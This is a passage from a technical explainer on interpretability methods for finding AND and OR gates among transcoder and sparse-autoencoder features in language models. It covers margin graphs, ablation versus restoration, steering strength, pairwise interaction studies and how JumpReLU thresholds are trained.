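The edges can then show what made the difference. Between two prompts, a child's pre-activation changes by the sum of the changes in its edges, plus any change in the constants. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 1.4 from the dialogue features on the Batkin prompt. On the Jordan prompt, it receives 1.3 from them and −0.9 from a known-entity feature. Its pre-activation is 1.0 lower on the Jordan prompt, and inhibition accounts for 0.9 of that. Contrasting prompts work equally well for an AND gate that lacks an input, if one prompt supplies the input and the other doesn't,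 but someone has to guess the right pair of prompts first.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that doesn't require such a guess. Researchers could ablate features one at a time and look for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

This search favours AND-NOT gates because of the edge formula. Ablating a parent subtracts its edge from the child's pre-activation, so it can directly switch on an inactive child only if the edge is negative and larger in magnitude than the child's shortfall from threshold. The search will usually miss an AND gate with a missing positive input, because the missing parent is already at zero and ablating it changes nothing. It can find such a gate only indirectly, when the ablated feature was suppressing the missing parent. Finding the rest would require activating missing features instead of ablating active ones, and there are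 far more missing features to test.

The search can also miss a gate when inhibitors are redundant. If two known-entity features each contribute −0.9 to the child with the exciting edge of 1.4, its pre-activation is −0.4. Ablating one inhibitor raises it only to 0.5, still below the threshold of 1.0, so the child fires only if both are ablated.

Both the shortfall and the size of the edge matter. Suppose that ablating one known-entity feature could affect three inactive features, each with a threshold of 1.0:

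| Inactive feature | Pre-activation | Edge from ablated feature | Pre-activation afterwards | Fires afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 | yes |
| F2 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.97 | no |
| F3 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | no |

F2 is the closest to its threshold and F3 receives the largest push, but only F1 comes on.

### The margin graph

Li's margin graph carries out this calculation for every feature in the next layer at once. Li developed it for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream itself instead of imitating an MLP. The parent belongs to an autoencoder at one layer, the children belong to an autoencoder at the next, and the model's own attention and MLP lie between them. To predict what happens when one parent changes:

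1. Run the model once and record the pre-activation of every child, whether it is active or not.
2. Write the intervention as a change $v$ in the earlier residual stream. For an ablation, $v = -a_s d_s$, the parent's activation times its decoder direction, with a minus sign.
3. Estimate how $v$ changes each child's pre-activation. With $J$ for the derivative of the next layer's residual stream with respect to the earlier one, and $E$ for the children's encoder directions, the estimate is $\widehat{\Delta h} = E J v$.
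4. Add the estimated changes to the recorded pre-activations, again for every child.
5. Apply the activation function again to decide which children are active and how strongly.

An ordinary attribution graph uses the same estimate but skips the last step. It adds the changes only to children that were active at the start, so it can't predict that a new child will come on, and it doesn't set a child to zero when it should go off. With $h$ for the pre-activations, $a$ for the activations, $S$ for the activation function and $P$ for a mask that keeps only the originally active children, the two predictions are

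$$\hat{a}_{\text{attribution}} = a + P\,\widehat{\Delta h}, \qquad \hat{a}_{\text{margin}} = S(h + \widehat{\Delta h}).$$

Most of Li's autoencoders use TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest positive pre-activations. Under this rule, an inactive feature's margin is its distance below the smallest pre-activation kept, as long as that cut-off is positive. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three children have pre-activations of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. If an ablation lowers the second to 1.7, the third replaces it, even though the third's pre-activation hasn't changed. The true activations go from (3.0, 2.0, 0) to (3.0, 0, 1.9). The attribution graph predicts (3.0, 1.7, 0), while the margin graph predicts all three correctly.

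Li proves that the margin graph is exact when the part of the model between the two layers is affine along the intervention, which means that its output changes in a straight line as the intervention grows. If $f$ maps the earlier residual stream $x$ to the later one, the condition is

$$f(x + t v) = f(x) + t J v \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

If there are also no ties between pre-activations, then $S(h + \widehat{\Delta h})$ equals the true activations after the intervention, including those of features that switched on or off. This is because a pre-activation is an affine function of the residual stream, so under this condition the estimated pre-activations equal the true ones, and applying the same rule to them gives the same activations.

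In the local replacement model behind a transcoder's attribution graph, the condition holds by construction for a parent and child in consecutive layers, because frozen attention and normalisation leave only linear steps between them. For these pairs, the margin graph is equivalent to comparing edges with margins, including when the child is inactive. Li does not freeze attention or normalisation, so the tests below measure how well the prediction holds when the rest of the model can change in response.

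### Tests on sparse autoencoders

Li used five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, four on versions of Pythia-70M and one on Pythia-160M, both small language models made for research. Li also used one public ReLU pair on Pythia-70M and trained eight more TopK pairs on that model. In the main pair, at layers 3 and 4, each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active at a time. Li ablated every active parent at 512 positions in held-out text and compared the predictions with an exact rerun.

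On the five public TopK pairs, 74 to 89 per cent of single ablations changed which features were active in the next layer, compared with 92 per cent on Li's own pairs. The features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations on the public pairs.

The next table gives the median error of each prediction. An error of 0 means the prediction is exact, and predicting no change would give an error of 1. In the three-child example above, the attribution graph's prediction would have an error of 0.92.

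| Autoencoder pair | Attribution graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 (main pair) | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Li's own pairs | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| ReLU pair, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

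The margin graph does better on every pair, but the attribution graph is already fairly accurate on the ReLU pair. It is less accurate on the TopK pairs because a feature that enters a TopK selection jumps from an activation of zero to roughly the cut-off, however small the change that pushed it over. On these pairs, the activations of features that switched moved about 6 to 10 times as far as their pre-activations. A ReLU feature that crosses zero starts from an activation of zero without jumping, so ignoring the crossing adds little error. This explains why such features carried only 5 per cent of the squared change on the ReLU pair.

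JumpReLU's activation jumps, as in TopK, but its threshold is fixed, as in ReLU, so one feature turning on doesn't force another off. Li defines the margin and the margin graph for JumpReLU but reports no measurements for it and tests no transcoders. So we don't know how often single ablations switch features in a JumpReLU transcoder, or how much of the change those features carry.

The moving cut-off matters a lot in TopK transcoders. Li also tried updating every pre-activation but comparing it with the old cut-off. Across ablations and two milder interventions combined, the median error on the main pair was 0.516 with the old cut-off and 0.033 with the new one. In a transcoder with fixed thresholds, the two versions are the same.

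Most of the remaining error comes from curvature in the model, as the theorem implies. When Li replaced the single derivative with an average over five points along the intervention, the median error fell from 0.033 to 0.00003.

The margin graph also predicts which inactive features will become active. On the public TopK pairs, 80 to 90 per cent of the features it predicted became active, and these made up 82 to 92 per cent of all the features that did. Li then compared several methods by giving each the true number of newly active features, leaving only which ones to predict. On the main pair, 85 per cent of the features selected using the margin graph were correct, compared with 43 per cent when selecting the features closest to the cut-off and 3 per cent when selecting those with the largest predicted increase. F2 and F3 in the earlier example show how each of these two shortcuts can fail.

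In a TopK autoencoder, a feature that turns on after an ablation was not necessarily inhibited before, because it may have taken a slot that another feature lost. A list of features "one ablation away" from firing would therefore mix AND-NOT gates with side effects of the competition for slots. With fixed thresholds, an ablation can directly turn a feature on only by removing inhibition, so the list would be easier to interpret.

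Features just below the cut-off also account for much of the disagreement between autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Li rewrote the feature directions of one autoencoder as sparse combinations of another's and used these combinations to translate attribution graphs. The translation reproduced 85 per cent of the original graph, measured by squared edge size, when it could use all of the second autoencoder's features, but 47 per cent when it could use only the active ones. Adding the tenth of inactive features nearest the cut-off recovered 73 per cent of this loss, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth. Some of what one autoencoder represents with an active feature can therefore correspond to features just below the cut-off in another.

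### Where the prediction fails

The margin graph's error grows with the number of parents ablated and can exceed the attribution graph's. On the main pair, ablating all 16 active features together gave the margin graph an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the attribution graph's 0.631. Averaging derivatives over five points reduced the margin graph's error to 0.124, so that version or a rerun of the model is a better choice for testing a large group of parents.

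The margin graph failed in a more surprising way when Li used the predicted activations to predict the model's output. The prompts had the form "The author near the cabinets", where the verb should agree with the first noun, not the second. Li scaled or ablated one feature and measured the change in the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. Li then tried to reproduce that change by putting the predicted activations into the model. Over 4,893 interventions on the main pair, the average error was 0.146 with the attribution graph and 0.285 with the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

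Even with the exact activations, the average error was 0.269, because the test held the autoencoder's reconstruction error at its value from before the intervention, while in the model it changes too. When one feature replaces another in a TopK autoencoder, the decoded vector can change a lot even though the residual stream barely changes, and the reconstruction error changes to offset this. On the public TopK pairs, the features that switched produced a decoded change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change. Some of the switching may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

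Leaving out the change in reconstruction error also makes predictions across two layers very inaccurate, and following one gate into the next would require such predictions. When Li converted the middle layer's predicted activations back into a residual stream and passed that on, the error two layers later was 0.999 for the margin graph and 0.884 for the attribution graph. Keeping the prediction in the residual stream and applying the activation function only at the last layer reduced the error to 0.053. The omission might matter less for the ReLU pair, because its switching features produced a decoded change only 0.045 times the size of the model's own, but Li ran the output and two-layer tests only on TopK autoencoders.

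The margin graph doesn't necessarily save time either. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, predicting 48 interventions at one position took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.9. On an Apple M4, the margin graph wasn't faster until 192 interventions. Li recommends an exact rerun for anyone who only needs the new activations. For a single suspected gate, that means removing or restoring its inputs in the model and checking whether the child feature responds.

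## Confirming a gate by removing and restoring inputs

The most direct way to test a suspected gate with two parents is to run the same prompt four times, with both parents present, only the first, only the second, and neither. In each run, we record the child's activation and the output of interest, such as the logit of the answer. We then use the four activations in the interaction formula.

The next table compares three invented JumpReLU children. The AND child has a threshold of 1.0 and the additive child has a threshold of 0.3, but both have edges of 0.9 and 0.5 and no background. The OR child has a background of 1.8, a threshold of 2.0 and two edges of 0.3. Each child adds twice its activation to the answer's logit, and the parents also add 0.5 and 0.3 directly.

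| Parents present | AND child | Logit | OR child | Logit | Additive child | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| First only | 0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1.4 | 2.8 | −1.8 | −3.6 | 0 | 0 |

The AND child fires in only one of the four runs, but the logit stays above zero when one parent is missing because the other parent still contributes to it directly. These direct contributions cancel out of the interaction, so the logit's interaction is exactly twice the child's.

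The OR child fires a little more strongly with both parents than with one, since neither ReLU nor JumpReLU caps its output. The additive child also fires with either parent alone, so for a transcoder feature, OR and addition differ only in how much the activation drops when you remove one parent.

The run with neither parent distinguishes an OR gate from a child that fires on background input alone. It also tests whether the child acts like a simple sum with a threshold. If it does, a child with positive edges that stays off with one parent should also stay off with none. But removing both parents in the full model can change attention patterns and other features, and a child that came on with neither parent would not fit this description.

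Checking whether a feature with $n$ parents meets the definition of an AND gate takes only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible runs, one with all the parents present and one for each parent with only that parent removed.

### Removal and restoration

To run the model with only one of a feature's two parents present, we can start with both and remove one, or start with neither and restore one. Methods that search a whole model for a circuit usually work in one direction, changing one connection at a time, and the direction affects which gates they find.

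*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* compares removing inputs with restoring them. Removal starts from a run on an ordinary prompt (the clean run) and replaces activations with those from a run on a corrupted prompt. Restoration starts from the corrupted run and puts clean activations back. The paper argues that removal finds every edge of an AND gate but can miss edges of an OR gate, and that the reverse holds for restoration. Both methods find the edges of an "ADDER" gate, which sums its inputs. Edges found only by removal therefore belong to AND gates, and edges found only by restoration belong to OR gates.

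Its toy model is a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output a constant 1. If $x$ is the sum of their outputs, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is an AND gate and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ is an OR gate. The addition case uses $\text{ReLU}(x)$, with one head outputting 1.5 instead of 1. Three search methods all found both heads of the AND gate by removal, but by restoration two found only one head and the third found neither.

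A greedy search can find only one of a gate's two inputs. It restores one head, and because the output doesn't change, it marks that head as unimportant and leaves it restored. Restoring the other head then fires the gate, so the search attributes the effect only to whichever head it restored second.

The toy AND gate behaves like a ReLU feature with a bias of −1. With both heads present, its margin is 1, the same as each edge, so it only just qualifies as an AND gate. If an intervention left even 1 per cent of a head's output in place, the gate would stay slightly on.

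The margin leads to the same rule for a transcoder child with two parents. Suppose that the corrupted run turns off both parents but leaves the background alone. The child then falls short of its threshold by $q = \theta - b$, and in the clean run its margin is

$$m = A_1 + A_2 - q.$$

Removing parent 1 from the clean run switches the child off when $A_1 \ge m$, or equivalently when $A_2 \le q$. Restoring parent 2 to the corrupted run switches the child on when $A_2 > q$. Parent 1 is therefore necessary exactly when parent 2 cannot fire the child alone. In an AND gate, both edges are at most $q$, so removing either parent switches the child off, and restoring just one does not switch it on.

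In this derivation, an effect means that the child switches on or off. A search method usually counts any sufficiently large change, which makes the rule less reliable. At a threshold of 0.7, removing the capital parent lowers the child's activation from 1.4 to 0.9, but restoring that parent alone does nothing, so its edge looks like part of an AND gate. Removing the Texas parent and restoring it alone both have an effect, so its edge looks like addition. The search therefore finds an AND edge with no partner, even though Texas alone can activate the child.

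The 3-of-5 gate with edges of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.2 is more misleading. Removing any one parent lowers the activation from 2.5 to 2.0, and restoring any one parent alone does nothing, so all five edges look like AND edges even though no single parent is necessary. Removing the parents one after another distinguishes the two cases. An AND gate's activation drops to 0 at the first removal, but this child's activation falls to 2.0, then 1.5, and reaches 0 only at the third.

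Approximate methods need even more care. Linear estimation replaces each intervention with a derivative, which saves time but measures only the effect of very small changes. A transcoder feature has a derivative of zero below its threshold, so a child that is off in the corrupted run will show no restoration effects, even if any one of its parents could fire it alone. In the clean run, the same child has a derivative of 1 and shows an effect for every parent. Comparing the two runs would therefore label every child that is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run as an AND gate. The toy OR gate avoids this problem because its output starts rising as soon as its input rises from zero.

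### Logic gates in GPT-2 small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* applies the comparison to GPT-2 small on three tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice". In the greater-than task, a war that began in 1517 must end in a later year, and the corrupted prompt changes the start to 1501. In the agreement task, "Many girls insulted" should lead to "themselves", while the corrupted prompt uses "girl" and should lead to "herself".

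To check the labels on IOI, the researchers removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in the model's predictions, repeating this 30 times for each component. For edges labelled AND, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. These patterns match the definitions, so the labels are informative, at least on average.

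The inputs to the AND gates mostly came from components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, needed input from one head that detects repeated tokens and another that attends to the previous token. The inputs to the OR gates mostly had the same function and could stand in for one another.

We can't tell from this work how common AND gates are, because the counts varied with the search method even though the model was the same. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. A method that learns which edges to keep found mostly ADDER edges and few AND or OR edges, probably because it scores edges individually and an AND gate's effect is divided among its edges. Linear estimation also found few OR edges.

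The comparison also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, it will contain many ADDER edges that restoration would have found with a looser cut-off, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND edges. The paper calls this misalignment. To measure it, the researchers kept the removal circuit for IOI at 100 edges and varied the restoration circuit from 60 to 140. They estimated that many ADDER edges were mislabelled as AND when the restoration circuit was much smaller, and as OR when it was much larger. They settled on circuits of equal size.

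Giving the two circuits the same number of edges reduces these errors, but it also makes the number of edges found only by removal equal the number found only by restoration. Each number is the circuit's size minus the number of edges the circuits share. A direct count would therefore give as many AND edges as OR edges in any model.

The nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads and MLP layers. An AND gate at an MLP might involve thousands of neurons, and one at an attention head might depend on the head's attention pattern. The method also evaluates each edge by its effect on the model's final predictions. With a transcoder, we can read the child's activation directly instead of inferring from the output whether it fired.

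### Steering strength

The calculations so far assume that removing a parent sets its activation to zero. Many published interventions make a larger change. Ameisen and colleagues usually set each feature to the negative of its original value, as they did in the addition experiments. This changes the parent's contribution from $A$ to $-A$, so the child's input falls by $2A$.

Setting a parent to minus its value can make it look necessary even when the child stays on without it. For example, at a threshold of 0.3, the Texas parent's edge is 0.9 and the child's margin is 1.1. Removing the parent lowers the child's pre-activation from 1.4 to 0.5, which leaves the child on, but setting the parent to minus its value lowers the pre-activation to −0.4, which switches the child off. The same mistake occurs for any parent whose edge is at least half the margin but smaller than the margin.

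If we multiply the parent's activation by a factor $M$, the child loses $(1-M)A$. For a positive edge, it switches off when

$$M \le 1 - \frac{m}{A}.$$

A parent is necessary exactly when the right-hand side is zero or more, so factors between 0 and 1 are enough to test for necessity. Lowering the factor gradually gives more information than a single strong intervention, because the factor at which the child switches off gives the ratio of margin to edge. In the example, this switch-off factor is about −0.22. At a threshold of 1.0, where both parents are necessary, it is 0.56 for Texas and 0.2 for capital, so the child fires only when Texas is above 56 per cent of its strength on this prompt.

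Negative values also put the model in a state that no text produces, since ReLU and JumpReLU transcoder features can't have negative activations. They can still be useful when the transcoder represents only part of a concept and leaves the rest in the error node. Ablating the feature then removes only part of the concept, so a child that stays active may still depend on the concept. Steering the feature to a negative value can compensate, but this tests whether the child depends on the concept, not whether this particular parent is necessary.

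Restoration has the opposite problem. If the child's threshold is 1.0 and the Texas parent supplies 0.9, the Texas parent can't make the child fire by itself. But if we restore it at 1.2 times its usual activation, it supplies 1.08 and the child fires, so the capital parent would appear unnecessary. We should therefore restore a parent at the activation it has on the clean prompt.

The choice of layers can also exaggerate effects. When testing supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They call this kind of validation very coarse, since it mostly checks whether groups of features move in the expected direction. That is enough to show that two groups are connected, but a claim about a gate depends on how far the child feature moves.

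### Constrained patching

The layer range matters because a CLT feature writes to many layers. In constrained patching, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, change what the feature writes to each of them, and restart the model from the last layer in the range. Within the range, the rest of each MLP output keeps its original value, so the intervention can't cause further changes there. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

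Constrained patching over a range of layers is useful for testing direct edges. If one parent helps to activate another within the range, patching the first leaves the second unchanged, as the margin test assumes. The range should end just before the child's layer, because ending it earlier misses some of what the parent writes to the child. Suppose a parent has an edge of 0.9, made up of 0.3 from each of three layers, and the child's margin is 0.7. Removing the whole edge would turn the child off, but a range with only two of those layers removes 0.6, so the child stays on and the parent wrongly appears unnecessary.

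If the range extends past the child, the intervention can't change the child. In an experiment on an acronym prompt, for example, the features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through later features for saying letters of the acronym, which begin at layer 13. Ameisen and colleagues expected that as they extended the range, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features would level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range froze more of the later features.

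With the right range, constrained patching is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. It subtracts the parent's output and measures the resulting change in the child's input. That change passes through the same weights and frozen attention patterns that determine the edge, so the child's pre-activation must fall by about the size of the edge. The drop can differ from the edge because the original model recomputes its normalisation divisors, which the graph holds fixed.

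Running the four-run test this way therefore mainly checks the margin calculation. It can reveal a forgotten bias, an incorrect threshold or a shift in normalisation large enough to reverse a close result. It adds little evidence that the two inputs act as a gate in the model's later computation. To test that, we have to let the model's own MLPs respond and look at the output or later features.

The agreement is looser in such comparisons. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A predicted gate is therefore more trustworthy if it comes immediately after its parents than if it comes many layers later.

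The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects is better evidence than a confirmed direct edge, because influence includes paths through several features. When the graph ranks one feature as a strong influence on another, ablating the first tends to have a relatively large effect on the second. The correlation doesn't measure how many of those effects involve gates. For the invented Austin child, the graph ranks Texas above capital at every threshold, and ablating Texas always lowers the child's activation at least as much as ablating capital does. A measure based on ranks therefore barely distinguishes a gate from plain addition. The experiment also ablated features one at a time, but measuring an interaction requires removing them in pairs.

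### Pairwise effects in transcoders and autoencoders

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured pairs of CLT features in Llama-3.2 (1B) and Gemma-2 (2B). They wanted to find the few features most worth explaining. Their basic method scores each feature separately by multiplying the change in what it writes by a derivative. A variant called FAP-Synergy reconsiders features near the cut-off, in case they matter mainly in combination with others. It pairs each one with eight features that are already safely in the set and calculates

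$$\text{Syn}(f, g) = M(\{f, g\}) - M(\{f\}) - M(\{g\}),$$

where $M$ is how much of the model's original behaviour a set of features recovers relative to a baseline. This is the interaction with the value for "neither" set to zero. A feature that works well with its partners moves up the ranking, but a redundant one doesn't move down.

This procedure rescued a feature in layer 0 of Llama that responds to words beginning with J, such as "Java" and "Jacob". Its synergy with a layer-5 feature for given names was +0.156. Chen and colleagues suggest that the letter makes the model more confident that "Jacob" is a name. Its synergy with another layer-0 feature, specific to "Jacob", was −0.375, which they interpret as redundancy because both features provide evidence for the same token.

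The positive score isn't enough to identify an AND gate. The J feature may be a parent of the name feature instead of sharing a child with it, or the two may interact much later in the model. Even if they share a child, the score matches the AND pattern only if it equals everything that the pair recovers. A score of +0.156 also fits two features that each have most of their effect without the other.

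Accounting for synergy helped modestly when the feature set was small. On IOI with 50 features, the KL divergence, which measures how far the reduced model's predictions are from the original's, fell from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. With 200 features, FAP-Synergy and the basic method gave the same results.

Chen and colleagues also found that replacing a single CLT feature often had no effect on the output. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect. They attribute the frequent lack of effect to redundancy and compensation. AND gates alone would make single removals more noticeable, because removing one parent removes the gate's whole contribution. But if other features make up for that contribution, the gate can switch off without changing the output.

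In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder on each prompt, kept or removed random subsets of them, and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They used 256 subsets to fit an additive model, in which each feature has a fixed effect, and a pairwise model, which adds a term for each pair of features. They then tested the predictions on another 128 subsets.

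The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the additive model can't explain. Many of the residuals were small across the 18 settings tested, which combined three language models with six behaviours. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.0218, so the additive model explained about 98 per cent of the variation. The pairwise model still ranked new subsets more accurately than the additive model in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.9782 to 0.9959.

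A small residual might seem to rule out gates, but a calculation with a single AND gate shows why it doesn't. Let the behaviour be 1 when both of two features are present and 0 otherwise, with the four combinations equally likely. The variance is 3/16. The best additive model predicts 0.75 for both features, 0.25 for either one and −0.25 for neither. It is wrong by 0.25 each time, a mean squared error of 1/16. The residual is therefore

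$$\frac{1/16}{3/16} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The additive model explains two-thirds of the variation that a perfect AND gate produces, and it correctly ranks the combination with both features above the other three. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't rule out a gate. If the other 14 features have large additive effects, the gate's contribution to the overall residual can be tiny. An OR gate has the same residual as an AND gate, 1/3, because squaring the interaction removes its sign.

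Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues added 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 (8B) in different combinations and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The additive model's rank correlation was 0.5874, and pairwise terms raised it to 0.7790. When a gate test adds several features to a model at once, their combined effect may therefore not equal the sum of their separate effects.

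### Attention heads that matter only in combination

Aghilar and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with all 1,024 combinations of ten attention heads from its IOI circuit. They replaced each missing head's output with its average value instead of zero. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name, first with each head as the only one of the ten present, and then with that head added to each combination of the others.

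Three heads had almost no effect or a slightly harmful one on their own but helped in the right company:

| Head | Effect when added alone | Extra effect in its best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | −0.235 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | −0.052 | 0.586 |
| 4.11 | −0.020 | 0.461 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe these heads as nearly invisible to ordinary single-head tests. Their single-head score adds one head while the other nine are missing, and restoring inputs one at a time like this misses AND gates. Removing the same heads one at a time from the complete set could give a different result. The last column also shows each head's best case among 512 combinations, so it overstates how much the head usually gains from the others.

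The pairs with the strongest synergy combined an induction head with heads that suppress the repeated name. The induction head and the duplicate-token head were the most redundant pair. This does not contradict the earlier result that an induction head needs input from a duplicate-token head, because that result concerns the connections into a single head rather than the joint effect of two heads on the answer.

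### From the output back to the child

An output can show an interaction even if no feature forms a gate. Suppose that the log-odds of an answer, the logarithm of its probability divided by the total probability of all other answers, are −4 without either parent, and that each parent adds 3. These contributions are additive, but the probabilities are 0.018 with neither parent, 0.269 with one and 0.881 with both. The interaction in the probability is 0.361, entirely because of the conversion from log-odds. Measuring logits avoids this problem, but interactions can still come from attention patterns, normalisation or several features acting together.

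A real gate can also barely change the output. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 99.97 per cent, a child that adds 2 to the log-odds raises that probability by less than 0.03 percentage points. Another feature may cancel the child's contribution or supply the same information when the child is off.

The child's activation in the four runs is therefore the evidence for a gate, while the output shows whether the gate matters on this prompt. To measure how much of the output's interaction passes through the child, we can repeat the four runs while holding the child at its original activation. For the AND child in the first table, we keep its activation at 1.4 even when a parent is missing. The logits become 3.6 with both parents, 3.3 and 3.1 with one, and 2.8 with neither. The interaction falls from 2.8 to 0, so all of it came through the child. Any interaction that remained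 would have reached the output by another route, such as attention or a different feature.

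## Whether the gate belongs to the model or to the transcoder

The four runs measure the child feature's activation, which the transcoder computes. The original model has no such feature, so the runs can show a perfect AND gate even if the MLP that the transcoder imitates only adds up the effects of the two inputs.

In an ordinary transformer, the jump in a JumpReLU feature must come from the transcoder. The model's MLPs, attention heads and normalisation steps are continuous functions, so a gradual change in their input can't make their output jump. (Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they send each token to a few of many small networks and can switch abruptly between them.) The model may still respond weakly below the child's threshold and strongly above it, or respond more to two inputs together than to the two separately. How well the threshold reflects such behaviour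 depends on how training sets it.

### How training sets a threshold

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, worked out how to train JumpReLU thresholds for sparse autoencoders, and the method carries over to transcoders. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature. For a transcoder, with $y$ for the MLP's output and $\hat{y}$ for the reconstruction,

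$$L = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}).$$

Training normally moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This fails for a threshold, because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves every feature on or off as before, and the loss stays the same. Averaged over a lot of text, however, the loss does vary smoothly with $\theta$, since some inputs always lie close to it. A straight-through estimator captures this average effect. It replaces the zero derivative with an artificial one whenever the pre-activation falls within a small window around the threshold. The quantity it estimates is

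$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta} = \left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid h = \theta] - \lambda\right) p(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the rise in squared error if the feature switches off, and $p(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The threshold stops moving when the average $G$ there equals $\lambda$.

Nothing in this rule requires the model to have a threshold. Suppose that the MLP writes exactly $h$ along the child's decoder direction for every positive $h$, that this direction has length 1, and that no other feature writes along it. Switching the feature off at $h = \theta$ raises the squared error from 0 to $\theta^2$, so training settles at

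$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}.$$

Penalties of 1.0, 0.49 and 0.09 give thresholds of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the three thresholds in the Texas and capital example. The same smoothly responding MLP would produce an AND gate, a child that needs only Texas, or a child with no necessary parent, depending on the penalty the researcher chose. The penalty also affects the threshold in a ReLU transcoder. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the activation, the same assumptions give the feature an encoder bias of $-\lambda/2$. Real features overlap, and training also changes their encoders and decoders, so these formulas illustrate the mechanism but don't predict real thresholds.

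A threshold can also remove noise. In a toy example by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the pre-activation is high when a concept is present. When the concept is absent, the pre-activation is low but not always negative. Switching the feature off when the concept is absent improves the reconstruction, so training raises the threshold until it excludes most false positives. We can't tell from a trained threshold whether it removes noise or a weak response that the model really makes.

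Other training choices affect the threshold too. A wide window lets inputs far from the threshold influence its value, which biases the estimate, while a narrow window makes the estimate noisy. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that grows with a feature's activation and then levels off, so it penalizes weak activations less than strong ones. The strength of the penalty still affects where a feature starts to fire.

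### Why the model may have real gates

MLP neurons are nonlinear, and a single ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 can compute the AND of two on-off inputs. But a model would need 499,500 neurons to give each pair of 1,000 inputs its own neuron.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer neurons are enough when only a few inputs are on at once. In its construction, each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. To find out whether A and B are both on, we average the outputs of all the neurons that read both. If A and B are both on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only A and an unrelated input C are on, only the few neurons in the group that also read C fire, so the average stays near zero.

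In such a network, the gate belongs to the MLP as a whole rather than to any one neuron. A transcoder feature that reads A and B and fires only when both are present could summarise it well. If the average is 1.0 for a true pair and 0.1 for an accidental one, a threshold of 0.5 also removes the interference. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task in a small network, also describes dense circuits rather than one neuron for each pair.

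Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND. The readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others. When only one input is on, the two groups cancel on average, but when both are on, the first group fires more strongly. An AND that we can read from an MLP's output may therefore be a by-product that the model never learned and doesn't use. These proofs concern on-off inputs and very large networks, so they show what is possible but don't establish how often it happens in language models.

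### Transcoder features that match single neurons

A more direct comparison comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, who looked for transcoder features that closely resemble one neuron. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in the study have gated neurons, each of which multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$\text{neuron} = \sigma(g)\,u.$$

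Here $g$ and $u$ are dot products with a "gate" direction and an "up" direction. $\sigma$ is a smooth function that is close to $g$ for large positive $g$ and close to zero for large negative $g$. At high activations, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of the two directions, or to their difference if $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the sum and the difference as the neuron's encoder directions. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron.

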